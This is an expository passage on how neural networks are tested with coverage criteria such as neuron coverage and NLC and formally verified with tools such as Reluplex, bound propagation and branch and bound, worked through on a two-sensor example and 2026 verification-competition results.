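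Sign-sign coverage doesn't reveal the violation either. Adding the test (0.5, 0.5) achieves this coverage if an output of exactly 0 counts as "not positive". Going from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5) switches off the first hidden neuron and the score, while the second hidden neuron stays off. Going from (0.2, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5) does the same with the hidden neurons swapped. The three tests cover both pairs of hidden neuron and score, and all three pass.

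K-multisection coverage does better here. Suppose each hidden neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data, and k is 10. Full coverage then requires, for each neuron, a test that puts its output between 0.9 and 1, and any such test violates the requirement unless the difference is exactly 0.9. With k = 5, the top section starts at 0.8, so outputs of 0.85 and 0 cover it without violating the requirement. A fine enough division therefore finds this fault, but the tester can't tell from the criterion how fine is enough. If the limit in the requirement were 0.99, it would take 100 sections.

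### Why testers don't cover every activation pattern

K-multisection coverage finds the violation because a single neuron determines the score. In a larger network, a fault can depend on a combination of neurons. Pei and colleagues imagine a classifier with one neuron that detects noses and another that detects red. The classifier mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. A picture of a clown would trigger this fault, but a test set without one can still reach 100% neuron coverage, because an ordinary portrait activates the nose neuron and a picture of a red car activates the red neuron.

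A much stricter criterion would require a test for every activation pattern, where each pattern now lists the state of every neuron. In a ReLU network, the inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat boundaries, and on that region the network computes a linear function, a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

Computers can efficiently find the largest value of a linear function over such a region by *linear programming*. In the sensor network, the pattern "first on, second off" gives the score x1 − x2. Its largest value for readings in range is 1, at (1, 0), which violates the requirement. Repeating this calculation for every pattern would account for every possible input, as verification requires. One arbitrary test per pattern would not be enough. The tests (0.6, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) cover all three of the sensor network's possible patterns without finding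 a violation.

The difficulty is that a network with n neurons can have up to 2^n patterns. Pei and colleagues count 268 neurons in the largest of the three digit classifiers in the *DeepXplore* experiments, so it could have 2^268 patterns, or about 5 × 10^80. Many of these are impossible, just as the two hidden neurons in the sensor network can't both be on, but someone would have to establish which ones. Coverage criteria avoid this problem by counting neurons, sections or pairs instead, but they give up the guarantee, which verifiers can keep only if they have ways to deal with many patterns at once.

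### How DeepXplore generates tests

A coverage criterion can guide the search for new tests as well as measure existing ones. DeepXplore, the system that introduced neuron coverage, starts with unlabelled inputs and several models trained for the same task. For images, the search works as follows:

1. Take a seed image that all the models assign to the same class, c.
2. Choose one model at random, F_j. The aim is to change its answer while the other models keep theirs.
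3. Choose a neuron n that no test has activated so far.
4. Compute how small changes to the pixels would affect this objective, where F_k(x)[c] is the probability that model k gives to class c and f_n(x) is the output of neuron n:

   Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ1 · F_j(x)[c] + λ2 · f_n(x)

5. Restrict the change to a realistic one, for example by making all pixels lighter or darker by the same amount, and change the image slightly in the direction that increases the objective.
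6. If the models now disagree, save the image as a test, record which neurons it activates, and move on to the next seed. Otherwise, return to step 3 with the changed image.

The search stops when the tests reach the desired coverage.

The coverage goal is the last term of the objective, λ2 · f_n(x), which steers the search towards images that activate new neurons. The oracle is disagreement between the models, and it is independent of the coverage goal. An image that activates many new neurons is saved only if the models disagree, and with λ2 = 0 coverage has no effect on the search, but the test can still detect a disagreement. Like any differential test, this one misses mistakes that all the models share.

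From 2,000 seeds per run, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each of the 15 networks. In one case, a driving network steered correctly to the left on a picture of a road but steered right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version. The search finds failures efficiently, but these results don't show that coverage helps, because the terms in the search objective that push the models to disagree could account for all the failures.

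Pei and colleagues tested this by running the search on handwritten digits with and without the coverage term. In three runs, the term raised neuron coverage by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points but reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%, in one run from 871 to 776. They defend this trade-off by arguing that the disagreements became more diverse. Their measure of diversity, the average distance between a generated image and its seed, rose by 7% to 30%.

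Their measure of diversity is weak evidence, though. According to their description, DeepXplore could only lighten or darken the images in this experiment, so a larger distance mostly means a larger change in brightness. Another of their measurements gives better support. In a digit network with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared on average 74 of about 84 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared only 46. So neuron coverage responds to at least one kind of variety that testers want, variety of classes.

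### Do test sets with higher coverage reveal more faults?

Researchers soon questioned whether higher coverage means better tests. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its conclusion in its title. Harel-Canada and colleagues studied neuron coverage in 2020. According to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), they found that increasing neuron coverage can be counterproductive, because it may produce less natural inputs and may even correlate negatively with fault detection.

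In one of the more detailed comparisons, Yuan and colleagues first asked whether coverage reflects the variety of a test set. They used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, 10,000 noisy images made by adding random noise to only 100 of those images, and 100,000 noisy images made the same way. They measured how much each set added to the coverage that the training data had already achieved. For one network, with a threshold of 0.75, the real images added 2.15 percentage points of neuron coverage, the 10,000 noisy images 2.52, and the 100,000 noisy images 4.54. The largest set also added the most coverage under most of the other established criteria. Yuan and colleagues concluded that these criteria depend more on the number of inputs than on their variety.

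Adding tests to a set can raise its neuron coverage and the number of failures it finds, but can't lower either. Coverage and failures will therefore tend to rise together in any study that doesn't compare sets of the same size, even if coverage itself contributes nothing to finding failures.

Yuan and colleagues then compared the ordinary test images with *adversarial examples*, images that an attacker has changed slightly to cause errors. They made the adversarial examples from the 50,000 training images, and more than 98% of them fooled the network, which gave about 49,000 failures. The network was right on over 92% of the ordinary test images, which gave fewer than 800 failures. Yet the ordinary images raised neuron coverage by 2.15 percentage points, more than the adversarial examples did (0.90 points for one kind of attack and 1.43 for another).

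Here the set with far more failures has lower coverage, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to neuron coverage. Each adversarial example is almost a copy of a training image that had already been counted, so it would probably activate few new neurons.

Boundary coverage, by contrast, rose sharply with the adversarial examples. To find out why, Yuan and colleagues perturbed 1,000 test images with the same kinds of attack but kept only changes that did not alter the prediction. With one of the two attacks, these harmless changes raised boundary coverage by 3.33 percentage points in one network, while all 10,000 ordinary test images had added nothing. So boundary coverage seems to rise with unusual neuron outputs whether or not they lead to errors.

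### The dispute over NLC

Yuan and colleagues think the older criteria fail because they treat neurons one at a time and reduce continuous outputs to a few states. They proposed a replacement, NLC, at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2023. In the same experiments, NLC ranked the test sets in the order they thought correct. For the network above, NLC rose by 1.03 with the real images, 0.47 with the 100,000 noisy images and 0.05 with the 10,000 noisy images. The adversarial examples raised it by 2.4 or 22.9, depending on the attack.

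At the same conference in 2026, Kim and colleagues argued that NLC isn't a coverage criterion. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped introduce surprise coverage, one of the criteria that performed poorly in the 2023 comparison.

Their main objection is that NLC can fall when someone adds a test. They argue that coverage should never fall, because a new test doesn't undo what the earlier ones exercised. In their example, two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give 5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5.

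Yuan and colleagues had noticed this and updated NLC only when a new input increased it, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If 10 and −10 come first, NLC reaches 100 and stays there when the other two are added. If 5 and −5 come first, it rises to 25 and then to 62.5. Kim and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling real test sets 20 times. The gap between the highest and lowest values was 0.84% to 4.22% of the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

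A 10% difference could easily change the order of two similar test sets. But it is far too small to explain the rankings reported in 2023, where the real images had at least twice the NLC of the noisy ones in this network.

Kim and colleagues also object that NLC has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. In every case they examined, the last layer contributed over 89% of the total, even though NLC is meant to reflect all the layers. Because NLC adds up the absolute values of the covariances, it can give the same figure to layers whose neurons are related in different ways. They suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume over which the outputs spread, but acknowledge that this would not solve the basic problems.

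The lack of a maximum seems a less serious disadvantage to me than it might appear.

Maximum neuron coverage can be too easy to reach. Yuan and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 training images alone bring one network to 100% at a threshold of 0.2, after which neuron coverage can't guide further testing.

The more damaging criticism concerns the rankings NLC was supposed to reproduce. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a more varied test set, or one with more failures, must have higher coverage. Kim and colleagues reply that a set containing only unusual inputs can reveal many faults and still leave ordinary behaviour untested. In conventional software, a single test that exposes a bug usually covers less code than a large set of tests that all pass.

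Kim and colleagues also looked for counterexamples to Yuan and colleagues' assumption that harmlessly perturbed images should rank below ordinary test images. They created 101 *mutants*, versions of a network with deliberately introduced faults, and checked how many each set of images could detect. The ordinary images detected 44 and the perturbed images 46. This result casts doubt on an ordering that was meant to hold in general, though a difference of two mutants doesn't show that perturbed images are better tests.

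So the 2023 rankings are weak evidence for NLC, because they depend on a disputed idea of what coverage should measure. They still show that neuron coverage can be lower for a set with many more failures.

### Coverage as a guide to the search

A coverage measure can be useful for finding new tests even if it is a poor way to grade a finished test set. *TensorFuzz* (2018), by Odena and Goodfellow, was an early attempt to use coverage this way. It applied *coverage-guided fuzzing*, which repeatedly makes random changes to inputs and keeps the changed inputs that increase coverage, to neural networks.

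Kim and colleagues accept this use of NLC. They call the fuzzing experiment in the 2023 paper properly designed and criticize the rankings instead. In the experiment, Yuan and colleagues started with 1,000 test images and applied changes such as shifting, rotating, blurring and brightening. The guided searches kept a changed image only if the change was within set limits and coverage increased. Each search ran for at most 10,000 rounds or six hours. The table gives the number of faults among the images each search kept, for one type of network.

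| Guide | CIFAR-10: faults / images kept | ImageNet: faults / images kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 |
| K-multisection coverage | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Boundary coverage | 8 / 10 | 5 / 6 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 |

Testing with NLC found the most faults on both data sets. On CIFAR-10, the wrong predictions it found were also spread more evenly over the ten classes than those from random changes. Neuron coverage found far fewer faults than random changes did, but a larger share of the images it kept were faults (59% against 47% on CIFAR-10). That could matter to someone paying people to check each image. K-multisection coverage, which did best in the sensor example, kept no images.

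The random search is only roughly comparable with the guided searches. It kept every image without checking the size of the change, while the guided searches could try up to 50 changes per round to find an acceptable one. Many of the counted faults may also be variations on one earlier fault rather than separate weaknesses, because each search returned the images it kept to the pool and could change them again. Still, the gap between NLC and the other guides is large, and those searches all followed the same rules.

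Some evidence also supports criteria based on the inputs instead of the neurons. Kim and colleagues describe a method by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) that uses a second network to summarise each input by a few features, then measures how many combinations of those features the tests include. They report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection.

The evidence doesn't settle whether higher coverage finds more faults. Results vary by criterion, and Guo and colleagues still list the relation between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. Most studies also count only adversarial examples as faults. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing criteria on mistakes developers really make, such as badly chosen training settings, but nobody has yet assembled a comprehensive collection of such faults.

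### What a coverage figure says about a specification

The coverage formulas contain no precondition or postcondition, so a tester can compute coverage from the network, the tests and, for some criteria, the training data, without knowing what the network is supposed to do. Lowering the limit on the disagreement score from 0.9 to 0.3 would make the tests (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6) both fail, and raising it to 1 would make the requirement true for all readings in range, but neuron coverage would be 100% in either case. The tests (7, 2) and (2, 7) would also give 100% neuron coverage, even though they lie outside the precondition.

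Low coverage can be more informative. If a ReLU neuron outputs 0 on every test, the tests haven't checked the weights that the next layer applies to it, as in the example above with the mistaken factor of 5. This reasoning is weaker for thresholds above 0, because a neuron that stays below the threshold can still affect the prediction.

High coverage means only that the tests have exercised what the criterion counts. Only the oracle's verdicts on individual inputs provide evidence that the network meets its specification. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that DeepXplore can't guarantee that a network satisfies a given safety property. In the two-sensor example, an engineer could truthfully report 100% neuron coverage and no failed tests while 1% of the allowed inputs violate the requirement.

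## How does a verifier prove or refute a property of a network?

A verifier starts by writing the network, the precondition and a violation of the postcondition as one list of constraints. For the two sensors and the requirement y ≤ 0.9, the list is:

- 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 (the precondition)
- a = x1 − x2 and b = x2 − x1
- p = ReLU(a) and q = ReLU(b)
- y = p + q
- y > 0.9 (the violation)

If some choice of values satisfies every line, its x1 and x2 form a counterexample and the property is false. Solvers call this outcome "sat", for satisfiable. If no choice of values satisfies every line, the property is true, and solvers call the outcome "unsat".

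Every line except the third is linear, and linear programming can quickly determine whether a set of linear constraints has a solution. The ReLUs cause the difficulty, because p = ReLU(a) means that either a ≥ 0 and p = a, or a ≤ 0 and p = 0. Choosing one alternative for every ReLU gives an activation pattern. A network with n ReLUs has 2^n patterns, and the methods below are different ways to avoid going through them all.

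### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the *simplex method*, a standard algorithm for linear programming, to handle ReLUs directly. The simplex method gives every variable a trial value and repeatedly corrects values that lie outside their limits. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function, and corrects these violations in the same way.

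On the two-sensor query, a simplified run could go like this:

1. Set every variable to 0. This breaks only the last constraint, y > 0.9.
2. Raise y to 1. Since y = p + q, raise p to 1 as well.
3. Now p is 1 but a is 0, which breaks p = ReLU(a). Raise a to 1.
4. Since a = x1 − x2, raise x1 to 1. This makes b equal to −1, and q = ReLU(−1) = 0 still holds.
5. All constraints hold, so (1, 0) is a counterexample.

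The search did not have to consider separately whether a unit was on or off. Some searches do, and a proof has to rule out every possibility. Katz and colleagues therefore let Reluplex split a ReLU into its two cases, but only after it had repaired that ReLU five times. Reluplex also keeps deriving tighter limits for the variables. If the limits show that a unit's input is always positive, or always negative, the unit needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

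The first experiment compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with a four-hour limit. Two solvers decided none, two decided two each, and a commercial linear programming tool decided three. That tool was quick on queries that didn't require splitting cases and ran out of time on the rest. Reluplex decided all eight, each within 93 seconds.

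Reluplex checked ten properties across the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each of which has 300 ReLUs. It proved the property in 130 cases, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time in five. The reported times add up to about ten days. For the first property, it needed about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, far fewer than the 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs in a single network.

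Of the 36 refutations, 35 concerned one property, about the advice given when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues report that the networks' behaviour there later turned out to be acceptable. The remaining counterexample exposed a real fault. On that input, the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

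### Why no method is fast on every network

Reluplex is complete in principle, and later verifiers for ReLU networks can be too. Bollig explains that this is possible because properties of such networks can be expressed in *linear real arithmetic*, a logic in which an algorithm can decide every statement, given enough time.

Katz and colleagues argued that the verification problem is *NP-complete*. This means that anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but a method that could always find one quickly, or show that there is none, would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their argument translates one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. In 3-SAT, each variable is true or false, and the task is to satisfy a list of conditions such as "s or t or u". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can compute whether a condition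 holds:

1 − ReLU(1 − (s + t + u))

This is 1 if at least one of the three variables is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network sums the results for all the conditions, and the verifier must determine whether the sum can equal the number of conditions. A fast verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

The translation also has to stop the network's inputs from taking values such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues proposed requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for a small ε. As printed, this doesn't work, because both terms are 0 at x = 0.5 and the input passes. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0 would work, since for x between 0 and 1 the expression is 0 only when x is 0 or 1.

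*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) fixed flaws in both halves of the original proof, so the conclusion stands. It also found that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU units, and that the problem stays hard even for very restricted networks, whose weights and constants take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), showed that the problem is also hard for networks with only ReLU units. It is therefore unlikely that anyone will find a useful class of networks for which verification is always fast.

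"Always" matters here because NP-completeness concerns the worst case. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks that use gadgets like the one above to encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools decided all 100 networks.

### Interval bounds

Bound propagation often lets a verifier avoid solving the constraints exactly. The simplest kind, *interval bound propagation*, starts with the range of each input and works out the range of each later value.

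For a weighted sum, the largest possible value comes from taking the upper limit of every term with a positive weight and the lower limit of every term with a negative weight. The smallest value comes from the opposite choice. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0. In the two-sensor network:

- x1 and x2 both lie in [0, 1].
- a = x1 − x2 lies in [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1], and so does b.
- p and q both lie in [0, 1].
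- y = p + q lies in [0, 2].

So y ≤ 2. This bound is correct, but it does not settle whether y ≤ 0.9, which is false, or y ≤ 1, which is true. The score could reach 2 only if both hidden units output 1 at once, but the first would need readings of (1, 0) and the second (0, 1). Interval bounds do not capture this conflict because the verifier computes each unit's range separately, even though both units depend on the same two readings.

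Intervals are quick to compute, though, and they show which units can change state. If a ReLU's input lies in [0.2, 0.7], for example, the unit is on for every input in the region, and the verifier can treat it as linear. Only *unstable* units, whose input range includes both positive and negative values, need further work. Both hidden units of the sensor network are unstable.

### Linear bounds

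*Linear bound propagation* keeps some of the information that intervals lose. Instead of a fixed number, each limit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. For this the verifier has to enclose each unstable ReLU between straight lines. If its input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

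In the sensor network, l is −1 and u is 1 for both units, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1) / 2. Adding the limits for the two units gives:

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1) / 2 + (x2 − x1 + 1) / 2 = 1

The readings cancel, so the verifier has proved y ≤ 1 for the whole input square. This bound is exact because the network is so simple. In deeper networks, the straight lines introduce some error at each unstable unit, and that error accumulates through later layers.

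Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower limit on ReLU(z). With slopes of 1 for the first hidden unit and 0 for the second, the lower limit on the output is y ≥ x1 − x2, which can be as low as −1. With a slope of 0 for both, it is y ≥ 0. A verifier can search for the slopes that give the tightest limits. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, improves its limits by *gradient ascent*, making many small adjustments in whichever direction helps most.

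### Branch and bound

If the limits are too loose to prove a property, a verifier can divide the problem into smaller cases and compute new limits for each. This is *branch and bound*:

1. Compute limits on the output for the current case. If they satisfy the postcondition, this case is proved.
2. Otherwise, choose an input in this case and run the network on it. If the output violates the postcondition, stop: the property is false.
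3. Otherwise, split the case in two, either by halving the range of one input or by assuming that an unstable ReLU is on in one case and off in the other.
4. Repeat for every case that is still open. When none is left, the property is proved.

For the two sensors, one split on the first hidden unit is enough. In the first case x1 ≥ x2, so the second hidden unit is off and y = x1 − x2, whose maximum is 1, at (1, 0). In the second case x2 ≥ x1, so the first hidden unit is off and y = x2 − x1, whose maximum is also 1, at (0, 1). The two cases cover all possible readings, so this is another proof of y ≤ 1. The engineer's actual requirement, y ≤ 0.9, is false, and the first case is enough to show this, because running the network on (1, 0) gives a score of 1.

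The verifier can also prove the property by splitting the inputs. Halving the range of each reading divides the input square into four smaller squares, and interval bounds alone give y ≤ 1 on each of them. With these cruder bounds, the proof takes four cases instead of two.

Whether it is better to split inputs or ReLUs depends on the network. PyRAT's developers split inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so dividing up the input space is manageable. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each once would produce 2^3072 boxes.

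Branch and bound on the ReLUs eventually ends, because once every unit is fixed as on or off, linear programming gives an exact answer for that case. A tool that splits ReLUs can therefore be complete, although it may need exponentially many cases. The PyRAT team describe their tool as complete for ReLU networks in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

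The leading tools rely mostly on fast bounds for this work. α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds on graphics processors, taking into account the assumption that a unit is on or off. It also adds *cutting planes*, extra constraints that every real solution satisfies but that exclude some of the values the linear bounds allow. On smaller networks, it can use an exact solver instead.

### "Not proved" does not mean "refuted"

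The sensor network shows how the answer depends on the method as well as on the property:

| Method | Result | Is y ≤ 1? | Is y ≤ 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | y ≤ 2 | Not proved | Not proved |
| Linear bounds | y ≤ 1 | Proved | Not proved |
| One split and a run on (1, 0) | y ≤ 1, and the score reaches 1 | Proved | Refuted |

In the first row, the verifier gives the same answer for a true property and a false one. The second row contains the tightest possible limit, but it still doesn't refute y ≤ 0.9. A limit of 1 means that the score can't be higher than 1, but only an actual input can show that it ever gets that high.

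The input must also violate the property in the real network. Methods that replace the network with a simplified model can find a violation in the model that doesn't exist in the network. With the straight lines above, readings of (0.5, 0.5) could give each hidden unit an output of 0.5, and so a score of 1. That score violates y ≤ 0.9 in the model, but the real network returns 0 because the two readings agree. For this reason, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) warns that a verifier's negative answer can't always count as a violation. If the counterexample is false, the verifier has to refine its model and try again.

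Meng and colleagues note that this kind of verification deals with the worst case and doesn't show what share of inputs fails. The point (1, 0) is a real counterexample and refutes the requirement, but it doesn't show that violations fill 1% of the input square. Someone has to calculate or estimate that share separately.

### What verifiers could decide in 2026

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verifiers, gives the best overview of what they can do. In 2026, its regular track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 *instances*, each made up of one network, one property and a time limit. The limit was 20 seconds for the largest benchmark and 116 seconds for ACAS Xu. Thirteen tools took part, running on cloud computers of equal cost.

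The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters (weights and constants) to 138 million. Some classified images, and others controlled vehicles, predicted the state of a power grid, detected malware or estimated the remaining life of an aircraft part. Many used only ReLUs, but some used other functions that are harder to bound.

The table gives the results for the four leading tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one.

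| Tool | Decided | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN decided 94% of the instances, and 63% of its decisions were proofs. Vibecheck was close behind with 92%. Its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

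SuperSimple is a useful comparison because it doesn't use branch and bound. It searches for a counterexample, and if that fails, it computes linear bounds once for the whole region. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. So most of the false properties in the competition had counterexamples that were fairly easy to find, while most of the proofs took more than one round of bounds. SuperSimple got no results on some benchmarks, which exaggerates the gap somewhat, but the pattern also holds on safeNLP, a benchmark of small networks that classify sentences. There, SuperSimple found all 662 counterexamples but only 161 of the 418 proofs.

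The overall percentages depend on which benchmarks the organisers include. SafeNLP supplied 1,080 of the 3,373 instances, and α,β-CROWN decided every safeNLP instance. Without safeNLP, the share of instances α,β-CROWN decided falls from 94% to 91%. The competition's ranking avoids this problem by giving each benchmark equal weight. The benchmarks also change from year to year (Kaulen and colleagues had 16 in the regular track in 2025), so a change in the overall percentage is weak evidence of progress.

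ACAS Xu is a better guide to progress because its networks and properties are the ones from 2017. The competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. Three tools decided all of them, proving the property in 139 instances and refuting it in 47. With a limit of 116 seconds per instance, this took at most six hours, compared with about ten days for the 166 cases that Reluplex decided. Some of the gain comes from better hardware, but a large part must come from the methods, since Reluplex was a first prototype and used no graphics processor.

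### Why a large network can be easier to verify than a small one

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a property is to decide, as the winner's results on six benchmarks show.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, a classifier of photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
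| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, but it left 77 properties of the vision transformers undecided, although those networks are about 2,000 times smaller.

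One reason is the precondition. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change, so the values of many of the network's units may barely change. Earlier experiments with Reluplex showed how much the size of the region affects proof time. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues proved local robustness within a distance of 0.01 in 6 seconds. For the same network and input, the proof at a distance of 0.1 took 14,560 seconds, or about four hours.

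Some kinds of computation are also harder to verify than others. Vision transformers combine information from different parts of an image by multiplying values that all depend on the input, and they use functions other than ReLU. These operations are harder to enclose between straight lines. The traffic-sign networks reduce many of their internal values to 1 or −1, so a tiny change in the input can make a value jump from one to the other. No tool proved any property of these networks, and all 36 of the winner's decisions were refutations.

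One network can be harder to verify than another that computes the same function. The benchmark Relusplitter takes an existing network and property and rewrites the network so that stable ReLUs become unstable, without changing any output. The rewrite does not affect whether the property holds, but it gives a verifier more cases to consider.

How the organisers choose instances also affects the figures. The transformer benchmark's creators removed properties that simple linear bounds could prove and those for which an attack had found a counterexample, so the remaining instances were harder than a random sample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 of them, but this is weak evidence that it handles transformers better. The creators caution that, with almost all known counterexamples removed, the benchmark may not reveal a verifier's false proofs.

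### The price of networks that are easier to verify

Developers can make a network easier to verify by taking its bounds into account during training, as in the robust training that Kohli and colleagues described, also called *certified training*. For a 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way, including interval bounds in the training objective. He then ran α,β-CROWN on each network to check 10,000 local robustness properties, one per test image, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property.

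In the table, the allowed change is the most that any pixel value may change, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. "Certified" means the network classifies the image correctly and the verifier has proved that no allowed change alters that classification.

| Images | Allowed change | Network | Correct | Certified | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
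| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out, using nearly 35 days of running time in total. The competition included 60 properties from this set, chosen to favour difficult ones, and α,β-CROWN decided 38 of them.

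Certified training also made the networks less accurate. Ladner and colleagues don't report how accurate the same six networks would have been after ordinary training. For a rough comparison, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Yuan and colleagues' coverage experiments was right on over 92% of the test images, at least 6 points more than the networks trained for changes of 2/255 and about 35 points more than those trained for 8/255. The designs differ, so not all of the gap is due to certified training. But part of the loss can be seen within the six networks, where raising the allowed change from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 26 points for the standard network and 28 for the wide one.

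The networks trained for larger changes had fewer timeouts. This need not contradict the ACAS Xu result, because the ACAS Xu test varied the region size on one network, while Kaulen trained separate networks for the two CIFAR-10 settings. Width had no consistent effect. The wide network had more than twice as many timeouts as the standard one at 2/255, but almost the same number at 8/255.

The timeouts also make it harder to say which network is more robust. At 2/255, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, 66.04% against 60.28% for the wide one. But a timeout counts as a failure to certify, even if the property is true. If every undecided property were true, the wide network would have the higher certified accuracy, 74.61% against 72.62%.

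## What happens to a test and to a proof when the specification is wrong?

The network violates the engineer's requirement for the two sensors, y ≤ 0.9, because readings of 1 and 0 give a score of 1. But the score should show how far apart the readings are, which here is 1, so the network is correct and the requirement is wrong. Perhaps the engineer assumed that the two sensors would never differ by more than 0.9.

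Suppose the engineer trusts the requirement and caps the score at 0.9. Every test now passes, and a verifier can prove the property. But the network understates the largest disagreements, which are the ones most likely to mean a sensor has broken.

### Five kinds of error

The table compares this error with four others. In the last row, an alarm should sound when the readings differ by more than 0.15, but the specification is a local robustness property that requires the same answer for all readings within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.5). That region includes the readings (0.6, 0.4), which differ by 0.2, so the alarm should sound for them but not for (0.5, 0.5).

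| Error | Example | What a tester sees | What a verifier reports | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition too narrow | Only readings with x1 ≥ x2 count, and the score is wrong for the others | Passes, unless some tests come from outside the precondition | Proved | Someone who knows which readings occur |
| Precondition too wide | The score must be at most 1, and the property allows readings above 1, which the sensors can't produce | Failures on impossible readings | Refuted, with an impossible reading | Someone who knows the sensors |
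| Postcondition too weak | The score must be at most 1, and the network always returns 0 | Passes, with a score of 0 in every record | Proved | Anyone who reads the scores |
| Postcondition contrary to intent | The score must be at most 0.9, and the network is correct | Rare failures on correct scores | Refuted, with a correct score | Anyone who looks at a failure |
| Distance that does not follow meaning | No alarm may sound near (0.5, 0.5) | Failures if the alarm works, passes if it never sounds | Refuted if the alarm works, proved if it never sounds | Someone who compares the readings with the purpose of the alarm |

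With enough tests inside the precondition, both methods give the same verdict in every row. A specification that is too strict causes failures, which somebody will probably investigate, while one that is too lax leads to passes and proofs, which people have less reason to question.

### Preconditions that cover the wrong inputs

MetaRoom, a benchmark in the verification competition, has an extremely narrow precondition. Its 100 networks classify objects in indoor scenes into 20 classes, a task for robots. The property requires the predicted class to stay the same when the camera moves slightly along one axis or turns slightly about another. Ladner and colleagues give 0.00001 m and 0.00025 degrees as examples of the permitted movement.

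The first figure is a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot travelling at 1 m/s would cover that distance in 10 microseconds, and if its camera took 30 pictures a second, the robot would move about 33 mm between pictures. Each proof covers a hundredth of a millimetre in both directions, so covering one metre of a straight path would take 50,000 proofs, with the camera always facing the same way. A single proof shows that a minute vibration won't change the answer, but almost nothing about whether the robot would still recognise a chair after crossing the room. The benchmark's creators do call the movements tiny, and a benchmark can be useful for comparing verifiers without covering a whole room.

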